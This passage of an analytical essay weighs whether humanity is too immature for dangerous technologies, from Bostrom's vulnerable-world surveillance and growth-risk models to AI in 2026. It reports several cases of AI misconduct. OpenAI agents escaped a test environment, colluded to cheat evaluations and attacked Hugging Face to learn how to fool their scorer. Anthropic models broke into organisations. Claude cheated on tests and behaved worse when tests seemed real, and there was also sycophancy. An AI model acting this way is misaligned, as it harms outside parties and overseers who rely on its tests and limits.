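He thought only two remedies were general enough to deal with most black balls. One was policing that could stop almost any individual before an attack, and the other was global governance that could settle the most serious disputes between states.

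To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that are always on. Software interprets what the wearer is doing and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculated that the system could cover the whole world for about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

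A system for stopping attackers would have to be extremely reliable. If it stopped 99.9% of 8,000 would-be attackers, eight would still get through. The world could survive that if each destroyed a city, but not if even one used a weapon that kills everyone. If the system also wrongly identified one person in 100,000 worldwide each year, it would accuse 80,000 innocent people, or ten for every real attacker. Bostrom expected that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept far worse, perhaps a hundred innocent people in prison for each plotter.

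If a single attack might kill billions, no country could opt out of watching its citizens. Bostrom compared a state that refused to do so for the sake of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, and argued that other states would have grounds to complain. Rival governments would also need a body above them with the power to dismantle weapons and inspect everywhere. The 1946 attempt to set up such a body for the atomic bomb failed, and Bostrom admitted that decades of fear during the Cold War had not produced one.

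He also explained why waiting for clear evidence might not work. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments would then have hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom recognised that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

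### Who guards the guardian?

Surveillance and global governance bring back the problem of who can act as the adult. The officers who watch the screens would come from the same population as the people they watch. Bostrom imagined software and other people monitoring the officers, but someone would have to control those too. A guardian could also prevent devastation without being wise or good, since, as Bostrom noted, a single superpower that was dominant enough could in theory stabilise the world by force.

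Past tyrannies usually faced threats from other countries. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Soviet citizens could see that people in the West lived better. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government would face neither threat, so it might last much longer than any earlier tyranny. If it also had good surveillance, a rebellion would be very hard to organise. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If such a government were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe.

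Suppose there is a 10% chance of a black ball this century and universal surveillance would prevent four fifths of such disasters, removing 8 percentage points of risk. If surveillance also had a 10% chance of producing an equally bad permanent tyranny, people would be better off without it. Nobody knows either probability to within a factor of ten, so the argument for universal surveillance seems weak until someone can show that a particular black ball is close.

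Bostrom took the danger seriously. He suggested requiring the consent of several independent bodies before the surveillance system could operate, and having it reveal only the information that an official legitimately needs. He also argued that a project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, since governments often pass harsh laws after an attack. But whether the earlier project would be better depends on who starts it, and surveillance could also radicalise people who resent it.

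In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted the premise, writing that he had not seen a data series showing that guns, poisons, germs, hacking or other such means were letting small groups do more and more damage. He also thought that reasoning from unlikely, extreme cases tends to produce bad policy, just as lawyers believe that hard cases make bad law. The lack of a trend is reassuring about familiar weapons but is weaker evidence about black balls, since the hypothesis is that one invention could make mass destruction easy when none did before.

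Narrower measures avoid much of the danger of tyranny. Bostrom suggested having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Background checks in some laboratories might help in the early years of a dangerous technique, when only specialists can use it. Like controls on plutonium, these measures work because an attacker needs something that few people have. They would therefore not have helped against the bomb made of glass.

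### Ord on an adolescent species

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, returned to human immaturity in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He argued that humanity's power to destroy itself has grown very quickly since 1945, while its wisdom has grown only falteringly. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If that span were an 80-year life, humanity would be about 16, old enough to get into serious trouble but with most of its life ahead.

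Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with most of the risk coming from technology. He gave about one in ten for AI with aims that conflict with humanity's and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, but only one in 10,000 for all natural causes together. The figure for natural causes is fairly well supported, because humans have survived them for some 2,000 centuries. The others are his own judgements, and reasonable people could easily differ from them by a factor of ten.

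He thought the problem was too little wisdom, and he did not conclude that technology should stop, because permanently giving up further progress would throw away most of humanity's potential. He wanted people to bring the risk down to a low, stable level and then take their time deciding what to do with the future. Among his examples, he cited the Biological Weapons Convention, whose staff of four had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. That comparison suggests some of the gap between power and wisdom would be cheap to close.

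His comparison with an adolescent is more hopeful than the one with a child and a gun, because teenagers do have to learn to drive. But it has the same weakness, because a civilisation has no fixed schedule for growing up.

### When speed lowers the total risk

If people must pass through a dangerous stage, they may be safer getting through it quickly. Suppose the stage carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. If it lasts 100 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 18%. If faster progress shortens it to 50 years, the chance is about 9.5%.

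A step risk does not fall this way. Suppose the stage ends with a dangerous transition that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe at any speed. The total risk is then about 26% for the slow route and 19% for the fast one. The fast route remains safer unless hurrying raises the transition's own risk from 10% to more than roughly 19%.

The calculation also assumes that the stage after the dangerous one is safe. If that next stage instead has a risk of 1% a year, people who take the slow route still face an 18% risk over the next century, while those who take the fast one face about 45%. Moving slowly is then better for that century, but it only postpones the problem unless people use the time to make the next stage safer or find a way to avoid it.

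*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) puts this reasoning into an economic model. It criticises earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. People who stop developing new technologies remain exposed to any dangerous ones that already exist.

Let *A* be the level of technology, *g* the rate at which it grows, and δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level. Technology takes a time of d*A*/(*gA*) to rise by a small amount d*A*, so the chance of surviving the whole path is

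exp(−∫ δ(*A*)/(*gA*) d*A*).

If *g* doubles, people spend half as long at each level, and the integral halves. An 82% chance of survival then rises to about 90%, the square root of 0.82, as in the example above. The hazard rate may rise in the short run as people reach dangerous inventions sooner, but the total risk still falls.

The danger may instead come from change itself, a transition risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat separately. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, the total risk depends on which inventions people make, not how fast they make them. If doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly risk, for instance because engineers have less time for tests, faster growth makes survival less likely. AI may well fit this second case better than the bomb does.

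### Buying safety with wealth

Growth might also help by making people more willing to give up consumption for safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while staying alive matters as much as ever. Economists have described a similar pattern, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once the country becomes rich.

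In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) applied this to the survival of civilisation. He suggested that people may now be living in a "time of perils", when their technology is advanced enough to destroy them but they are not rich enough to choose to spend heavily on safety. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, faster growth in such a world can raise the risk in each year but reduce the number of dangerous years.

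One hazard function that produces this result is

δ = *kA*<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>.

Here *x* is the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves, and they give up the rest for safety. Actual consumption is *A* × *x*. The number *k* sets the overall level of danger, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

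If γ is greater than 1 and β is greater than α, it eventually becomes optimal to cut *x* fast enough for the hazard to fall in proportion to *A* raised to the power

−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, this power is −1/3. When technology has improved eightfold, people allow themselves a quarter of the share they did before, so they are twice as rich and the hazard has halved. If the hazard starts at 0.2% a year and technology grows at 2% a year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 26%. At 4% growth it is about 14%.

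In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

This is a serious objection to relinquishment, but it depends on people choosing restraint sensibly on behalf of everyone. With pollution, rich countries have cut sulphur dioxide emissions enormously, because their own citizens breathe the gas, but have done much less about carbon dioxide, which mostly harms people elsewhere or in the future. Preventing extinction is more like cutting carbon dioxide, since any country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit.

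Rivalry causes a similar problem. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, includes the objection that fear of conquest can drive governments to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. In the model, wealth makes people cautious, but the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while their economies were growing.

The result also depends on the parameter values. If γ is 1 or less, people never value safety enough to bring the hazard down, even with good institutions. If α is greater than β, new technology adds more danger than restraint can remove. The model shows that growth can make people safer under plausible conditions, but nobody has measured α or β for existential risks, so it remains open whether those conditions hold.

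### How short is the time of perils?

The philosopher David Thorstad, in papers published from 2022 onwards, doubted that the dangerous period will end soon. He first considered a world in which it never ends. Let *r* be the chance of extinction in each century and *v* the value of a century that people survive. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only 4*v* if *r* is 20%. Removing this century's risk entirely would add *v*, whatever *r* is, because people would face the same danger again in the next century.

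Anyone who thinks the present danger is high, and that surviving it would secure an enormous future, must also believe that the risk will soon become very low and stay there. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, people can expect about 6,400 centuries afterwards. If it falls only to 1%, they can expect about 63. If the risk stays at 20% for 20 centuries before falling to 0.01%, they can expect about 115.

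Thorstad did not find the usual reasons for such a fall convincing. Growing wiser would have to cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and Ord did not show that it would. Thorstad also objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treated danger largely as a by-product of consumption, when the most worrying dangers come from knowledge, such as how to engineer a virus, which remains even if people consume less. Later versions of the model meet part of this objection by tying the hazard to technology, but they still assume that people can secure enough restraint by spending on it.

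His argument shows that anyone who believes in a short time of perils needs a specific reason why the risk would fall sharply, such as reliable protection against every engineered disease. It does not show that the risk will stay high, but it does weaken the comparison with a child, because a long wait achieves only delay if it leaves a civilisation no safer.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth from AI. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how long to use it. When they stop, the danger ends and they keep what they have gained.

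Jones assumed that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by a tenth but takes away a hundredth of everyone's remaining life. The gain and the loss are equal when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, so people should use AI until they are rich enough to value life that highly.

How long that takes depends on γ, the number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

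| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2 or 3, they stop within a few years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start at any of these values of γ, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption, the level at which the gain and the danger would balance.

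When γ is 2, consumption can improve life only up to a limit. Under Jones's assumptions about the value of life, even unlimited wealth would make life only about a sixth better than it is today, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it.

Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality than if it only raises incomes. A second century of good life may be worth nearly as much as the first. If people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% yearly chance of dying, an AI that halved that chance would raise the value of their remaining lives by a third. That would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%, even without any growth in income.

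The simple model leaves out any way to make AI safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended it to include growth from other sources and progress on safety during a pause. A 2025 correction showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases that the original calculation had missed.

Jones considered spending on AI safety in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, one of the papers behind his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's American output per person, to remove a 1% chance of dying. Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of output each year. For comparison, Jones estimated that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3% from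 Covid-19.

How much people should spend also depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones allowed for uncertainty about this and still concluded that spending at least 1% of output a year was justified in most of the cases he considered, even without counting future generations. This conclusion is more robust than the one about when to stop using AI, because it holds across widely differing estimates of the danger.

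### Russian roulette or surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch a superintelligence, Bostrom (2026) compared building one to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had. The patient may die on the operating table, but he will die anyway without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thought a superintelligence might cure nearly everything that kills them.

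He considered only the interests of people alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, so that the yearly chance of death stayed near 0.07%, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it whenever

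(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. Nearly all of the extraordinary tolerance for risk therefore comes from the assumption about ageing.

Waiting is usually better than launching at once if safety research is making progress. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*s*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

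where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching now, *s* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate with it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. With the same rate of decline, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and there should be no delay if it starts at 5%. Very fast safety research shortens the best delay because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow research often shortens it because waiting barely reduces the risk.

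Other ways of valuing life change the delay less than one might expect. In the case that starts at 50%, discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the delay to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before.

But after a 9.4-year delay, the launch would still have a nearly 19% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's decision to count only existing people matters most here. Someone who wants humanity to survive as long as possible should keep waiting until another year of research would reduce the launch risk by less than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. With the same rate of progress and a background extinction risk of 0.2% a year, that takes about 31 years, by which time the launch risk is below 2%. Humanity's overall chance of survival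 is about 92% with the 31-year wait, compared with about 80% with the 9.4-year wait. But at Bostrom's death rate, more than half of the people alive today would die of ordinary causes before the later launch, compared with about a fifth before the earlier one.

Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work and warned that his models do not support any particular policy. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström was not reassured, and in *Full speed ahead* he called the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances.

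Bostrom's practical advice was "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expected safety research to go fastest once people had the actual system to study, so he preferred to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. For this to work, the system has to be safe enough to study, and its owner has to be willing to pause. He thought a developer with a clear lead could use some of it to pause, but that the leading companies were then only a few months apart.

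He also listed ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, making progress explosive once the pause ended. A short pause might become a permanent ban, especially if a single international body controlled it and each new group of officials had its own reasons to delay. These are real dangers, but the models do not estimate how likely they are.

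Surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette in one respect, because a patient who refuses surgery is still ill, whereas a roulette player can avoid the danger by not playing. But a patient decides about his own life, and here a few companies or governments would decide about everyone's. Bostrom noted that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so no single date would suit everyone, even among people now alive.

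## How far the analogy fits artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2026

Nick Bostrom gave his best-known version of the "loaded guns" argument near the end of *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared people facing an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve until they far exceed human minds, to small children playing with a bomb. He thought people behaved too immaturely to handle such a powerful technology and would not be ready for it for a long time.

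Chace's *Book review Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's view that a sensible child holding a bomb would put it down gently, back out of the room and tell the nearest adult. But there are many children, and Bostrom thought the chance that all of them would put the bomb down was almost negligible. He also saw no "grown-up in sight". He therefore accepted that people are too immature for the technology but doubted that anyone could keep it from them. He concluded that they should put all their resourcefulness into making the technology safe.

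### Amodei's rite of passage

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei used a gentler image from the film *Contact*, based on a novel by Carl Sagan. An astronomer in the film says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems were mature enough to wield it.

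He asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel prize winner, appeared in a data centre around 2027 and worked ten times as fast as everyone else. A government would have to ask whether they were hostile. Even if they did whatever they were told, terrorists might hire them, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they worked peacefully, they might put most people out of work or change the world faster than anyone could adapt. Wiser users would help with some of these dangers, but not if the 50 million were themselves hostile.

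Amodei thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully. But he called the rite of passage "inevitable", and stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will nearly as fast. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would continue, and nobody could make them stop. He therefore wanted democracies to deny China advanced chips, and the machines that make them, for a few years, so that the democracies could use part of their lead to build AI more carefully.

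Sagan was less fatalistic. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) quotes a passage in which he imagined that some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. Amodei's own plan also depends on withholding chips from China. If a few countries can do that, they could presumably limit how many chips their own companies use. This would be politically difficult, but it is hard to call impossible while relying on the same kind of control abroad.

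Amodei's other essays of 2026 described the problem differently. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A wise but slow institution needs more time or faster procedures, not more maturity. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the systems were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones.

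In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build it.

Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company, and his argument in January served its interests. If AI is inevitable and dangerous, careful companies ought to build it, and Anthropic presents itself as careful. The call to slow down serves those interests less obviously, although a company that is ahead may gain from a slower race. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell AI, but they don't show that he is wrong.

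### A weapon that picks its own target

A gun fires where someone points it, but a misaligned AI system could cause a disaster even if its user were perfectly wise. Suppose there is a 4% chance that people disastrously misuse a system and an independent 6% chance that the system causes a disaster whoever uses it. The total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.94, or about 10%. Making every user wise and kind would reduce it only to 6%.

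Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, explains the two claims behind this worry:

- The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine as intelligent as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass.
- The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal. Examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing the final goal.

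A superintelligence might therefore resist people without hating them. It might also do exactly what they asked instead of what they meant. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy seals them in concrete coffins and puts them on heroin drips.

These claims show that a very intelligent machine could be dangerous, but not how likely that is. Amodei thinks pessimists mistake a conceptual argument for proof. In his experience, AI systems pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal. He is still worried, because some of those personalities could be destructive and the training is hard to control. In an Anthropic experiment, the company's AI system, Claude, cheated on tests after researchers had told it not to, apparently concluded that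 it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was acceptable because it would help them understand the tests.

Testing an AI system is also less informative than testing a gun, which works the same way on a range as anywhere else. Anthropic found that one version of Claude could recognise some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another version internally so that it treated tests as real situations, it behaved worse.

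Copies of a system can share a flaw too. Suppose 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) each have a 1% chance of misbehaving. If the chances are independent, about 12 will usually misbehave, and the others may be able to stop them. If they all share one hidden flaw, there is a 99% chance that none misbehaves and a 1% chance that all of them do. Both cases average 12 misbehaving agents, but the second is much more dangerous because if the flaw appears, no well-behaved agents are left to stop the rest.

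Bostrom also used a comparison that suits misalignment better than the bomb does. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that he sometimes pointed to people, who dominate the planet, and gorillas, fellow primates that are close to extinction. Gorillas could not protect themselves by becoming more mature, because their future depends mostly on what people do.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

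In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

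Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They mostly helped one another cheat on their tests, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. Their most common reason for attacking was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, because they mistakenly feared it would fail them for obvious cheating.

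Human carelessness clearly contributed. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably responsible for the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The company had also run so many agents that even a small gap was likely to matter. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 would do so is about 70%, and once agents can share what they find, the rest can use the same way out.

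But carelessness alone does not explain the attack, because the immaturity was partly in the technology. An ordinary program in a poorly secured container usually stays there because it does not search for a way out. These agents looked for ways around their limits and chose a target that nobody had given them. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes the investigators as saying that the agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers".

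The agents did not appear to be pursuing power or trying to hurt anyone. Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. An excerpt in the reader discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* shows that one agent refused to take part because it recognised the attack as malicious, which a gun cannot do. The incident is good evidence that AI systems will sometimes do serious, unrequested harm in pursuit of a trivial goal, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to take over the world. Amodei nevertheless fears that an equally misaligned group of agents could seize control of much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

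The investigation also had limits. Greenblatt says the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much the agents had compromised or whether the planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all the data came from one week. The investigators relied partly on AI agents for their analysis, and SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". METR took no payment, and the investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. But one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American accident investigators get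 after a plane crash.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that the company had still not disclosed everything. The independent evidence is therefore much better about what the agents did than about how badly their makers failed, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet say with much confidence how to divide the blame.

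Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that dated back to April. The company said the evaluations had been misconfigured, so people had again made a mistake before the systems did any damage. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge, describes Anthropic's incidents as less severe than OpenAI's, which may be true.

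For the "loaded guns" argument, it matters whether such cases show uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, though Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the distinction does not matter for his purposes. More careful people would probably have prevented most of the damage in July by sealing the test environments and watching them more closely. But those measures will become less reliable if systems get better at finding gaps, so researchers would also have to make the systems less inclined to look for them.

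### Nobody hands it over

The analogy assumes a parent who already has the gun and keeps it from a child. The people who would have to withhold AI are also building it, and some of them doubt that they are ready. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

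The analogy fits better once a company has a finished system and can decide who may use it, much as a parent decides who gets the key. But the attack on Hugging Face happened before that stage, so keeping the technology from the public would hardly have helped. Greenblatt attributes most of the attack to a model that OpenAI was using only internally, and estimates that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

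Preventing people from building such systems requires control over something they need. The basic methods are widely known, but training a leading system takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. In this respect, chips resemble uranium in 1946 more than a dangerous idea that anyone could use at home. Controlling them has the same weakness as the plan to put uranium under international control, because the United States and China would both have to accept limits while neither trusts the other. Better algorithms may let people build the same system with fewer chips, so the control would probably weaken over time.

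Amodei thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or perhaps even from the control of fire. Karpf replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable. Both may be partly right. Someone would probably have built powerful AI eventually, but that does not mean it had to arrive in the 2020s or be built by a few competing companies. Similarly, physicists in several countries would have discovered fission sooner or later, but the date greatly affected who got the bomb first.

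### Locking away only part of a system

Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler could propose a molecular factory without free-living replicators because the factory and the replicators are different machines. But the same AI system may design a medicine, write a persuasive speech and attack a computer network. A company cannot easily remove the dangerous abilities, because they depend largely on the same knowledge as the useful ones.

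Companies therefore train their systems to refuse certain requests, and some add a second program that checks for dangerous answers. Amodei writes that Anthropic's filter for biological weapons adds close to 5% to the cost of running some of its models. He considers it robust but admits that people can get around any model's safeguards. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to such weapons.

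His argument for these filters is one of the better applications of the "loaded guns" image to AI. Someone who can make a biological weapon today is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. People who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline to make one, but an AI tutor could give them the skill while they still want to kill.

If one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill, one in 100,000 has the motive, and the two are unrelated, then about 0.8 people in a world of 8 billion would have both. If AI gave one person in 100 the skill, that number would rise to 800. The increase would be larger still if skilled people are now less likely than others to have the motive, as Amodei suspects.

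Amodei thinks the best objection is that few such people would act. Making a weapon might take months even with help, and the attacker might catch the disease. If only one in a thousand would carry the plan through, the 800 fall back to 0.8. But no one knows the real figure, and he thinks attackers' lack of persistence is flimsy protection, since a determined terrorist group might be more patient than a disturbed loner.

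Some safeguards can be placed outside the AI system. Making a virus usually requires DNA, which companies produce to order. Amodei cites a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Requiring companies to check their orders would help against attackers with or without AI, without restricting people who use AI for medicine.

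Persuasion is harder to restrict than specialist knowledge. A filter can block information that only a few researchers need, such as how to make a particular germ more infectious, but health campaigns, election campaigns and dictators' propaganda all use much the same advice about how to change people's minds. A filter strict enough to stop the propaganda would probably block a great deal of ordinary writing, and a dictator with his own AI would not install it.

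### A tool that gives advice

Unlike a gun, an AI system can tell its user to calm down, so it might make people more mature as well as more powerful. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by an average of about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

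An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students was less encouraging. Students who could use an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than those who couldn't, but scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Both experiments used systems that are now old, and neither measured judgement about dangerous technology. But they suggest that the same technology can strengthen or weaken people's thinking, depending on its design.

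Companies do not always have a good reason to choose the better design, because a system that agrees with its owner may be more popular than one that warns him he is about to do something foolish. OpenAI gave too much weight to users' immediate approval in an update to ChatGPT, and withdrew it in April 2025 because it flattered them too much.

Amodei worries about more powerful versions of this influence. A system that got to know someone over years might gradually shape all of that person's opinions, and a government could use such systems to make its citizens loyal. People might also let AI tell them what to do and say at every moment, and their lives could then be good in some respects but not free. He still hopes that trustworthy AI will help people anticipate and prevent later dangers.

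AI may itself change how ready people are for it, which complicates the idea of waiting until they are ready. If good advice from AI would make people wiser, withholding it could delay the maturity that the "loaded guns" argument requires. If AI is already making them more dependent, they may become less ready the longer they use it. To learn which effect is occurring, governments could fund long trials that compare people with and without particular kinds of AI help, though the systems would probably change before the trials ended.

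### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop one technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, now wants to stop everyone from building it. He and Nate Soares deny that they are against technology. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them), making humans more intelligent, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

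They accept some harm to bystanders, such as the lung cancer that London's coal smoke caused during industrialisation. They make an exception for superintelligence because building it would risk everyone's lives, and the field is too immature for the odds to be good.

This argument depends on the odds as well as the stakes, since an extremely small chance of killing everyone might be worth taking to avoid a larger one. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the odds are awful. They believe that nobody understands AI systems well enough to give a superintelligence the aims they intend, so it would almost certainly have different ones. They would therefore oppose building one even if its owners were saints. They worry more about the immaturity of alignment science than about immaturity in people's characters.

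This makes the comparison with a child more hopeful in one respect, because a science can mature through research without any change in human nature. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the research is close to success, and they do not trust companies to judge when it has succeeded.

The pessimists disagree with Amodei mainly about how likely misalignment is. He thinks the behavior of real systems has weakened the old arguments. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical reply to his essay, quotes a comment saying that what he calls a hidden assumption about how AI systems pursue goals is a carefully argued conclusion. The reply expresses alarm that the supposedly responsible company offered only a "slight moderation" on a path likely to kill everyone. That is a fair complaint if the path is that dangerous. Present systems cannot settle whether it is, because people can correct them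 when they fail, and the pessimists' argument concerns systems that people could no longer correct.

### Old alarms and ordinary tools

Some critics think fear of AI belongs with earlier false alarms. The AI researcher Wilks (2019) called Bostrom's book closer to science fiction than to technical or philosophical analysis. He advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author knows anything about the technology.

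That was good advice, but it does less to discredit the warnings now that they also come from people who build AI. Expertise is not a reliable guide in either direction, as Robert Millikan's mistake about atomic energy showed. Past alarms are also hard to learn from, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Alarms about smaller disasters have a mixed record, since critics were wrong about trains but right about leaded petrol.

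Other critics doubted particular steps in Bostrom's argument. Brundage describes three objections:

- The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than everyone else.
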